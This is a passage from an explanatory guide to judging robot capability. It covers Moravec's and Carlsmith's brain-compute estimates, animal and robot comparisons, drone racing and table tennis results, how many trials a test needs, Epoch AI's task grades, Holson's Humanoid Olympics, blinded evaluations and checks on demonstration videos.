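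Moravec then placed animals on the same scale. The figures below come from his articles *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) and *Robots, After All* (2003). The last column shows the 2003 figures divided by 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue, the conversion rate he gives in both articles.

| Animal | MIPS, 2000 | MIPS, 2003 | Brain mass that the 2003 figure implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 g |
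| Lizard | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 g |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 g |
| Monkey | 5 million | 10 million | 200 g |
| Human | 100 million | 300 million | 6,000 g |

A mouse's brain weighs less than half a gram and a person's about 1,500 grams, so several of the figures in Moravec's table don't follow from his own scaling rule. The 2003 article gives two values for people, almost 100 million MIPS for emulating the brain and 300 million for a robot with a humanlike mind. Moravec called the scaling a "risky extrapolation", and the table is best read as a rough ordering in which any entry could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

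### A later estimate

The most thorough later attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, who was working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and counted floating-point operations, which are sums and products of numbers written in a computer's version of scientific notation. He asked how many per second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be lower, just as a bridge made with 100,000 bricks might need only half as many with a cleverer design.

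Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives most weight to a method that starts with signals between cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Separately allowing 100 to a million operations a second per neuron to compute whether it fires gives the same range.

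Carlsmith also redid Moravec's calculation. He objects that the retina does far more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates movement and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain could do anywhere from a thousand to a million times as much computation as the retina, depending on whether one scales by neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy. That range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain if one starts from Moravec's figure for the retina, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ if one starts from the neural networks.

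Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is well inside the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, but this agreement is not strong evidence, because the range covers a factor of 10,000 and Carlsmith says that the experts he happened to speak to may have leaned towards low numbers. Other estimates are higher. Grace (2015) cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate that simulating the brain's network of firing neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations a second.

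### Robots with enough computing power

Moravec used his scale to make predictions, which we can check against what happened. By 2003 he had postponed the predicted arrival of his universal robot to perhaps 2020, and he expected it to manage almost any simple chore with a lizard's 10,000 MIPS. He thought a guppy's 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide a working robot reliably through unfamiliar buildings.

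Robots got the computing power much sooner than the skills. In *You Are Here (Update)* (2018), a robot builder announced that his machines would carry Nvidia's Xavier, a $1,299 computer that performs 30 trillion operations a second. That is 30 million MIPS, three times Moravec's figure for a monkey and 3,000 times what he had thought sufficient for simple chores. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, on sale since August 2025 and a typical choice for a humanoid in 2026, has a maximum rating of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That rating is 20 times Moravec's estimate for a person and twice Carlsmith's central figure.

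The comparison on paper overstates the robot's capability. Nvidia's rating is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, whereas Moravec meant instructions that could add two ten-digit numbers. Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, while Moravec estimated that a brain holds 100 million megabytes, about 800 times as much. Carlsmith warns that his figures don't show which actual computers could match a person, since a processor sits idle if it can't store data or fetch it fast enough.

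Even a generous correction leaves these robots far above the lizard in computing power, so most of the explanation has to lie elsewhere, most likely in software. Moravec believed that computing power determined the pace of progress and that robot intelligence could grow in small steps, as animal intelligence had, without great theories. Carlsmith points out that modern programs get their abilities from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished program. One image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training also requires data, and a robot has to get much of its data by moving real objects, which a faster chip doesn't speed up. A robot's onboard computer can therefore be powerful enough for a task but lack the trained software to do it.

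Moravec's more modest scale, based on programs that existed, has held up better. He reported that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to perceive space coarsely in three dimensions. Finding objects in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so a computer with 10,000 MIPS could do it in under four seconds. An assessment can legitimately use computing power in this way, to estimate how fast a known method will run. A robot with too little computing power for a known method will react too slowly, but one with plenty may still lack a method.

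### The wasp with 400 neurons

The opposite problem is that some animals do a great deal with almost no computing power. Burden's favourite example is a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as a pupa. The adult can still fly, find other insects and infect them with its eggs, apparently with fewer than 400 neurons. Burden writes that with 400 neurons he would "struggle to invert a pendulum", a standard exercise for students of control.

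Moravec's conversion equates a neuron with about 1,000 instructions a second, which gives the wasp 0.4 MIPS, slightly less than the original Macintosh of 1984. Moravec said the conversion applies to groups of about a thousand neurons and is probably too low for a single neuron. Carlsmith's highest allowance for a neuron's decision to fire is a million operations a second. At that rate the wasp has 400 million operations a second, not counting its synapses, and the robot computer of 2018 still has 75,000 times as many.

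The figure of 400 neurons is in serious doubt. The wasp is almost certainly *Megaphragma mymaripenne*, which the entomologist Alexey Polilov described in the 2012 paper *The smallest insects evolve anucleate neurons*. Most of its neurons lose the nucleus and much of the cell body, but their fibres remain and may still carry signals during the wasp's short adult life. If so, the working total is closer to 7,400. The wasp is also only about a fifth of a millimetre long, and at that size air behaves more like syrup, which probably makes flight easier to stabilise.

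Despite both doubts, the example still holds in a weaker form. Even 7,400 neurons equal only 7.4 MIPS by Moravec's conversion, and no robot flies around and finds hosts with so little computing power. So an assessor can't treat a brain-sized computer as necessary for animal-like behaviour, and the robots of 2018 show that it isn't sufficient. Burden concludes that robots could do much more with much less computation if engineers had the right robot bodies and knew what to do with them.

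### Bees and a program learn the same kind of task

Comparing performance on a shared task avoids some of these problems, because the assessor sees what the animal and the program can do. Bees are useful for this comparison because biologists have tested their vision in ways that resemble tests of image-recognition programs.

Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published one such experiment in 2004. Each bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, then chose among four pictures on a far wall, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube next to the matching picture led to sugar water. Training used one picture each of star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Over three days each bee earned about 80 rewards for finding the exact match. The researchers then showed each bee a familiar sample and four new pictures, and the correct choice was the picture of the same kind as the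 sample. Bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures by kind.

Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues published a comparable program in 2019. It correctly sorted 72.8% of small colour photographs into five categories after seeing a single example of each. With five choices instead of four, the bees' 60% would correspond to roughly 55%. The program's score is higher, but the bees may have had harder pictures. Two of their four categories were flowers that look much alike, and from where a bee chose, each picture covered only about 20 by 20 points of its vision, compared with 32 by 32 for the program's photographs. Bees did no better at finding an exact match than at finding a picture from the right category, which suggests that eyesight limited them more than learning did.

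The program and the bee have close enough scores to compare how much computation each uses. The program needs about 20 million operations to classify a picture. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, and applying Carlsmith's figures for human cells gives its brain very roughly 10¹⁰ operations a second. About a third of the brain handles vision and learning. If a choice takes five seconds, that third performs about 20 billion operations, a thousand times as many as the program.

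Every step in calculating that factor of a thousand is uncertain. Five seconds is a guess, and half a second would reduce the factor to a hundred. Carlsmith's method is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred in each direction even for people. The choice of task also favours the program, because its designers optimised it only for learning picture categories, while the same parts of a bee's brain also have to deal with movement, distance, memory and smell. If this bias accounts for a factor of 50, the program's advantage falls from a thousand to 20.

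It is unclear whether Lee's program or the bees learned from less, because their prior knowledge is hard to compare. Lee's program saw one example of each new category, but it had first trained on thousands of photographs from other categories. The bees had whatever evolution and earlier foraging had given them, plus 80 rewarded visits, which they may have needed to learn the task rather than the pictures. They also got sugar for correct choices during the tests, though the researchers kept these sessions to about two visits per bee to limit further learning. A fairer test would give the program the same four categories and pictures as coarse as what a bee sees.

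*Putting a bug in ML* (2018) suggests that the way an insect's brain is wired helps it learn from few examples. It describes a computer model of the part of a moth's brain that learns smells. The model learned to read handwritten digits from only one to ten examples of each. With that little data, it outperformed standard methods, including ordinary neural networks, and it needed no earlier training on other data.

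The bee comparison is reasonable evidence that a program can match an insect at one visual skill without using more computation than the insect does. It does not show that robots have reached the level of a bee, since Lee's program cannot fly to the flowers it labels, land in a gust of wind or find the way home.

### Drone races

Neither method so far separates control from the body, which is hard to do. Valero-Cuevas and Santello (2017), in *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological and Robotic Grasp and Manipulation*, argue that behaviour comes from the interaction of body, task and nervous system. They give the example of the Pisa/IIT SoftHand, a robot hand in which a single motor closes all the fingers in the pattern that people use most. The hand is flexible, so the fingers adapt to an object's shape without any command to do so. An observer who saw only the grasp might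 attribute this adaptation to the controller rather than to the flexible material.

In a drone race, a program and a human pilot can control the same kind of body. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich, reports races between their program, Swift, and three human champions. The drones had the same weight, shape and thrust, and each race was three laps of a course with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, and it set the fastest time.

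Swift won 15 of 25 races against the human pilots, which shows that it could compete with them but not that it was the better racer. If it were only their equal, it would still win at least 15 about a fifth of the time. Its ten losses are more informative. Four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. The human pilots flew more cautiously when they were ahead, and they could often carry on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

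Swift and the human pilots had similar but not equal sensors. Swift used a camera on the drone and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The pilots watched the camera picture through goggles and could not feel the drone move. Swift also reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. The pilots' picture refreshed four times as often, but they had only a week to practise on the course. Swift had trained in a simulator that the researchers corrected with data from the real drone. It depended on the course looking much as it had before, so a change in lighting that would not affect a human pilot could have made it fail.

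Swift raced in a hall that its own developers had set up. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi organised by others. It beat other autonomous drones and then won a knockout against human pilots, including three former champions of the Drone Racing League. It had one forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres an hour. This win is better evidence than Swift's results because the developers had less influence over the conditions, although a knockout has few races and one collision can decide it.

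An assessor can conclude from these races that a program with onboard sensors can fly a small drone as well as the best human pilots over a marked course it has prepared for. Because the program and the pilots flew equally matched drones, the races compared their control, whereas a race between a humanoid robot and a sprinter would also compare their bodies. The races don't show how the program would perform in a forest, on a course with the gates moved, or against an opponent trying to cause a crash.

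### Table tennis

Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make the task harder with every shot, but the robot's body and the human's are less evenly matched. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, published in 2024 by David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the robot was an industrial arm that slid along rails. Fixed cameras around the table tracked the ball from several positions at once, while the human players could see it only from where they stood and had to move on foot. The robot couldn't serve, so the researchers changed the rules to allow for that.

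The robot played 29 people it had not played before, whom a coach had sorted by skill, and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost every match against the advanced ones. It had the most trouble with fast balls, low balls and heavy spin, and the better players discovered and exploited these weaknesses.

A result like this is easier to interpret than an estimate of operations per second, because the defeats show where the control fails. Spin is hard to judge from the ball's path until the ball bounces, so the robot had little time to correct its stroke. A very low ball forces the bat close to the table, where a collision could damage the arm. The trouble with low balls is partly due to the arm itself, and a nimbler arm might remove it without any improvement in the program. To rate the control alone, an assessor would have to let a person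 play through the same arm and cameras, as the drone pilots in effect did.

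## Testing robots on useful work

A table tennis match comes with rules and a score. Chores have neither, so an assessor who wants to know whether a robot can fold laundry must first decide what counts as folded, how long the robot may take and whether anyone may help it. These choices can change the answer completely. A sound test has six steps:

1. Define the task, including its start, its end and what counts as success. Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, does not simply call for a folded T-shirt. The shirt starts inside out in a wad and must end up right side out and "tolerably folded".
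2. Fix the conditions. The robot, objects, lighting and starting positions should stay the same between attempts, or vary according to a plan made beforehand.
3. Choose the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. A tester who stops after a good run will overstate the success rate.
4. Time the robot against a person doing the same job.
5. Change the objects and the place, then count again. This measures transfer.
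6. Record human help. Remote control is the obvious kind, but a person may also free a stuck robot, hand it the right tool or put the objects back for the next attempt.

The fifth step can be easy or hard, depending on what changes. Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that coping with a different background is basically "solved", at least for his company. His example of what remains difficult was a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles. A claim that a robot "generalises" therefore means little unless the assessor knows whether the testers changed the background, the object or how the object works.

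### How many attempts are enough

A robot that succeeds in ten attempts out of ten has not shown that it always succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

In other words, a robot that fails about one time in four still has a 5% chance of a perfect ten.

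The same formula gives the number of trials needed to support a high success rate. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 0.1% of the time, an assessor needs 0.999ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A quick approximation is to divide three by the failure rate. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Success rate to be shown | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
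|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

Galbot's pharmacy robot takes 40 seconds a trial, so it would need about 33 hours for 3,000 trials. A busy warehouse can collect that many in a week. A laboratory whose robot takes five minutes a trial would need 250 hours, not counting the time to reset the objects.

This arithmetic helps check company claims. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) covers a model for which Generalist claimed "production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills. It takes 299 flawless trials to support a 99% success rate on one skill. If a company spread those trials evenly over ten skills, each would get about 30, enough to support only a 90% success rate on any one of them.

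All these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the eventual job. If a robot picks up the same mug 3,000 times in one kitchen, the assessor learns very little about how it would perform in other kitchens.

Independence matters again when a job has many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and it can't recover from a failed step, it will finish about 60% of its 50-step jobs (0.99⁵⁰). This estimate can be too low or too high.

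This estimate is too pessimistic if the robot can recover from failures. Suppose it notices half of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same 99% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the robot finishes about 78% of its jobs. If it notices every failure, it finishes 99.5% of its jobs. Noticing and retrying failures can therefore make a robot far more reliable at the whole job, even if its individual movements don't improve.

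The calculation also underestimates how often a robot finishes its jobs when failures cluster in a few bad runs. If bad lighting spoils half the steps in 2% of runs and nothing goes wrong in the others, 99% of all steps succeed and the robot finishes 98% of its jobs.

Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gives too optimistic a result if small errors carry forward. A robot that grips a towel slightly crooked may complete that step but make the next fold much harder. Tests that start each step from a perfect position will miss this. It is safer to test the whole job, and to multiply step rates only when nobody has run that test.

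### Epoch AI's grades

Epoch AI applied most of these steps to published evidence rather than to robots of its own. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks in industrial work, household work and navigation. For each task they chose the robot that did it best, whatever its shape. They left out scripted and teleoperated machines, which make up the large majority of industrial robots in use.

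They judged each task on four dimensions (reliability, speed, cost and transfer) and gave it one of five grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
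| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sort packages; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a limited area or for limited purposes | Transport a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value | Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight; manoeuvre underwater |

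In the furniture task, the robot must build a model it was not trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. Research on this is at an early stage. The closest attempt is a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that positions planks so that a person can screw them together. It works with only one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles.

The cable task shows how much a grade depends on how the task is defined. The robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a PC case, and the computer must then boot. No robot has tried this. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If Rivière and Denain had chosen the battery pack as their task, the same skill might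 have earned one of the top two grades instead of "significant limits in lab".

Laundry folding has better evidence. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its robot has folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without human help, and it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. With about five failures, the result supports a true success rate of at least 98.8% for those napkins in that place. DYNA's claim that the robot worked at 60% of a person's speed is harder to accept. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so the claim implies that a person would need a full minute, which suggests that either the fold was elaborate or the comparison favored the robot. DYNA's robots also fold towels for paying customers, but no robot yet folds the full range of household clothing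 commercially, so the task remains graded "validated in lab".

Robot food delivery is a pilot deployment because the robots complete real orders but only in small zones. By February 2026, Uber Eats had used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and drones were delivering around Dallas and in Charlotte, North Carolina. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 km/h and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

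Warehouse picking is the best example of production deployment. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, in a zone without people. It calls a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, though an employee must first bring it to the right spot. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that reliability in such warehouses is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%.

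Interviews are weaker evidence than counted trials, and Rivière and Denain infer that some deployed robots are highly reliable only because customers keep using them. Continued use is some evidence of reliability, but a customer may also keep a robot that fails often if rescuing it costs little. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, and also that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Months of use can therefore show that a robot is worth having without showing how often it works without human help.

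Their argument that robots make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day also needs a correction. They say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but 20 hours is only 2.5 times an eight-hour shift. A robot 3 times slower would do 83% of one worker's daily output, and one 10 times slower would do 25%. The argument is more convincing for a home, where the robot can fold laundry while the owner is out.

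Cost gets the least attention of the four dimensions. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 household robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit. Figure's humanoid, which they report costs $130,000, would take 14 years, even if it never needed a repair.

Their main conclusion is that robots work where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Operators can arrange a warehouse around the robot, but homes change constantly. They therefore regard transfer to new surroundings as the main bottleneck.

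Companies have since claimed progress on this point. Generalist said in August 2026 that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes, as Understanding AI reported. Physical Intelligence says its model π0.7 can do tasks that nobody explicitly trained it to do, according to OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain*. If independent tests confirm these claims, some of Epoch AI's grades from February will be too low. The tests would need to report success rates on tasks that someone outside the company chose.

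### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson's challenge of September 2025 was a test of this kind, since the companies did not choose the tasks. He offers a reward for the first general-purpose robot to do each task autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, in at most ten times the time he took. The table shows the 15 tasks and who had completed them by January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
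|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door with a lever (nobody) | Self-closing pull door with a lever (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt (nobody) |
| Tools | Clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Unlock a door with a key (Physical Intelligence, easier version) |
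| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange (nobody) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Physical Intelligence announced its ten tasks about three and a half months after Holson published the list. He had expected the hardest ones to take a year or more, and he has since shortened his forecast for home robots. Scientific American credits the company with 11 tasks, probably because its robot also peeled an orange. The company doesn't count the orange because the robot used a metal tool, which the rules forbid.

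Physical Intelligence's version of the key task also differed from Holson's. Holson wanted the robot to take a keyring dropped into its hand, then find and align the right key without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the key up from a table. Holson still lists a one-handed version as unclaimed.

A medal requires only one success, but the company also published averages. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robots succeeded 52% of the time and on average made 72% of the progress needed to complete a task. If successful attempts count as 100% progress, the failed ones got about 42% of the way on average. A robot with a 52% chance of completing each chore would complete three in a row only 14% of the time.

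The robots took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Most tasks also required up to nine hours of new demonstrations. That is little work for a company that wants to add one skill, but a lot for a household with hundreds of chores.

The experiment's baseline is probably its most informative part. Physical Intelligence gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from pictures and text but not from robots. That model completed no tasks and averaged 9% progress. The company's own model had already learned from many other robot tasks, so the comparison is good evidence that broad robot training helps with new skills. The comparison doesn't show that the robot can perform those skills without task-specific data.

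Holson also found that his tasks did not measure what he had intended. He thought that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, and that turning a sock inside out would require a hand with many fingers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts." Physical Intelligence's robots did the tasks with cameras and pincers. Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist can reveal force indirectly, because it shows the knife bend and the bread give way. Assessors should be careful about using a task as a proxy for an ability, since a robot may be able to do the task without that ability.

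Averages from different sets of tasks are also hard to compare. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots failed 48% of the time. Both figures can be correct, because a failure rate depends on the tasks, how much the robot trained for them and the time limit.

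In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. It has another 15 tasks in five events:

- Eggs: catch a thrown egg, fry and serve one sunny side up, and separate a yolk using the shell.
- Tools: clean up a large ketchup spill, hammer in a nail, and wind and throw a yo-yo.
- Bedroom: make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, and put a cover on a duvet.
- Fingertips: open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback, and sort a hand of cards.
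- Full body: help a person carry a coffee table through a door, take out the trash, and get into a car and fasten the seat belt.

Several of these tasks require speed, which none of the first 15 did. A robot moving at a tenth of human speed can't catch an egg. Other tasks are long, such as the duvet cover task, which has a time limit of 46 minutes.

In early September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids at the Beijing Games in August struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Robots had done parts of other tasks. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots had made beds in homes they had not trained in, but Holson's task requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. Tesla's Optimus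 had dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin, but no robot in their survey had taken a bag out of an indoor bin and closed it.

Seven months without a winner is only moderate evidence that current robots can't do the tasks, because the prize is a medal, companies have other priorities, and nobody announces failed attempts. Still, Physical Intelligence said that its work on the ten tasks was not a focused research project. If the second list were equally easy, some company would probably have completed it for the publicity by now.

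Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* also claims progress on what remained of the first list. It reports that a robot from the Chinese company Star Motion Era peeled an orange without tools in 1 minute 47 seconds and beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and the sock. The article gives no success rates and mentions no confirmation from Holson, so the claim is best treated as a lead to verify.

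### Blind comparisons

Many research questions about robots are comparative, such as whether a new training method is better than the old one. The laboratory's staff usually hope that it is. They also arrange the objects before each trial, decide when a robot has failed and fill in the score sheet, and they could favour the new method at any of these steps without meaning to.

An unusually careful study at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a robot learns a task better if its model has first trained on many others (TRI LBM Team, 2025, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*). The team trained a general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a particular task, and compared it with models that had learned only that task. The comparison took 1,800 trials on real robots and, by Epoch AI's count,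 47,000 in simulation.

In the trials on real robots, an operator arranged the objects to match a reference image overlaid on the camera view. Each competing model then attempted the task once, in random order. The operator reset the objects to the same arrangement between attempts, without knowing which model was running. After all the models had tried, the operator set up a new arrangement. Because the models faced the same arrangements at nearly the same time, a change in lighting would affect them all about equally.

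Operators answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the operators about success in 2.3% of cases and about individual questions in 6.3%. If scorers make mistakes on 2% of attempts, researchers can't use their scores to show that a robot fails only 0.1% of the time.

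The team ran each model 50 times per task and condition on real robots, and 200 times in simulation. For a robot that succeeds about half the time, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 trials and 7 with 200. Two models would have to differ by roughly 20 points for 50 trials each to separate them reliably, ignoring the gain from matching the arrangements. A study of this size can therefore miss a fairly large difference.

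The fine-tuned general models did better overall, both on tasks from the original training and on new ones. Their advantage was greater when conditions changed. On 16 of the original simulated tasks, they clearly beat the single-task models on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when the team changed the conditions. In one difficult new task, setting a breakfast table, the general model beat a single-task model trained on all the demonstrations while using only 15% of them. Without fine-tuning, the general model was no better overall than the single-task models in simulation, and it was worse on real robots under normal conditions.

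The fine-tuned model also did worse on one simulated task in each condition. The first was turning a cup upside down, where the robot didn't move in 89 of 200 attempts. The worse result on the second had no such obvious cause and may be partly chance. The team allowed up to a 5% risk of a false difference on each task, so with 16 independent tasks the risk of at least one false difference could be as high as 56%. Chance can't plausibly explain 10 clear wins out of 16.

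The absolute success rates are a poor measure of how good robots are, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for the models to succeed about half the time, when differences are easiest to see. A time limit can also change a result. Robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* describes the opposite as usual, with robots failing in reality at things that are easy in a simulator. The likely cause of the mug result was that the simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time. When the team applied the same limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to a similar level.

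Although the tests were blinded, the institute chose the tasks and built all the models it compared. The TRI LBM Team also found a mistake in how it had prepared the training data, which may have hurt the general model's performance before fine-tuning. The margins of error apply only to the particular trained models tested, so they don't include how much the results would vary if the team trained the same models again.

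RoboArena, a shared benchmark, spreads the work over many groups. Volunteers run two policies (the trained programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements) and judge which did better. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this tournament format because running robots is expensive and direct comparisons require fewer trials. No two comparisons are quite the same, but the results can be combined into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If policy A has rating R_A and policy B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is:

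P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A policy rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time. The rating only ranks the policies against each other, so the leader could succeed at 95% of its tasks or at 20%, as long as the others do worse.

A popular ranking also gives people a reason to cheat. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. If a policy would win half its comparisons, but an evaluator who favors it abandons a third of those it is losing, its recorded win rate rises to 60%, which adds about 70 points to its rating. Organizers can reduce this problem by counting an abandoned comparison as a loss for the evaluator's own policy, or by not letting teams judge their own work.

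### What to check in a demonstration video

Most people, including many assessors, see a robot for the first time in a video that its developer has made. Such a video can be honest and still leave out nearly everything that a test would record. These are the main things to check:

1. Was a person controlling the robot? Look for an explicit statement that the whole video shows autonomous operation. Rivière and Denain judged that a video of 1X's Neo watering plants did not appear to be autonomous. Without such a statement it is safer to assume that a person helped.

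2. Did the developer change the speed? Rivière and Denain found bedroom-tidying videos that ran at up to ten times normal speed, and a Skild AI video whose speed varied, which made the robot hard to time. Falling objects are a useful check. Anything heavy takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so a fall of 0.15 seconds means that the video runs at triple speed. Holson banned sped-up videos from his first challenge but dropped the rule for the second, joking that getting robot companies to comply was "level impossible".

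3. How many attempts did the developer make? A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes, and the developer needs only one for the video. A long uncut recording is much better evidence. Figure showed a humanoid sorting packages for an hour without cuts, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, and viewers could see it struggle and recover.

4. Did the robot train on these objects, in this room? In Physical Intelligence's videos, the robot turns the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which made Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on those particular locks. The company's own account of collecting data for each task supports them. Ask for a second video with a lock that the robot has never encountered.

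5. What did people do before and around the shot? Someone may have peeled the vegetables, as in demonstrations of the cooking robot Zippy. Rodney Brooks raised the same point about the humanoid half-marathon, when he asked Scientific American how many support staff and vehicles had followed the robots along a route mapped in advance.

6. Did the robot achieve the result or only make the movements? Some of Holson's readers complained that robots in the first challenge had waved a sponge around without cleaning much. His second list therefore includes the ketchup spill, and the counter must have no residue left on it.

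## Projecting progress from trends and bottlenecks

Testing a robot shows what it can do now. To predict what robots will do in 2030 or 2036, an assessor must also assume a pace of change, and that assumption often affects the prediction more than the test results do.

The humanoid sprint shows how simple extrapolation can fail. The best time over 100 metres fell from 21.50 to 8.64 seconds in a year. If it falls by the same number of seconds again, the 2027 time will be about −4 seconds, which is impossible. If it falls by the same percentage each year, it will be 3.5 seconds in 2027 and 1.4 seconds in 2028. Even 3.5 seconds is probably impossible on foot, because the grip of a runner's feet on the track limits how hard it can push itself forwards. If the maximum force equals the runner's weight, it can accelerate at about 9.8 m/s², and 100 metres takes at least √(2 × 100 / 9.8) ≈ 4.5 seconds.

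Race records are also a poor basis for projecting progress, because the entrants change every year, teams can lengthen their robots' legs between races, and much of the first year's gain probably came from one-time fixes to obvious faults. Prices, shipments, the amount of training data and success on fixed tasks are better measures, though each has its own problems.

### Success rates, prices and shipments

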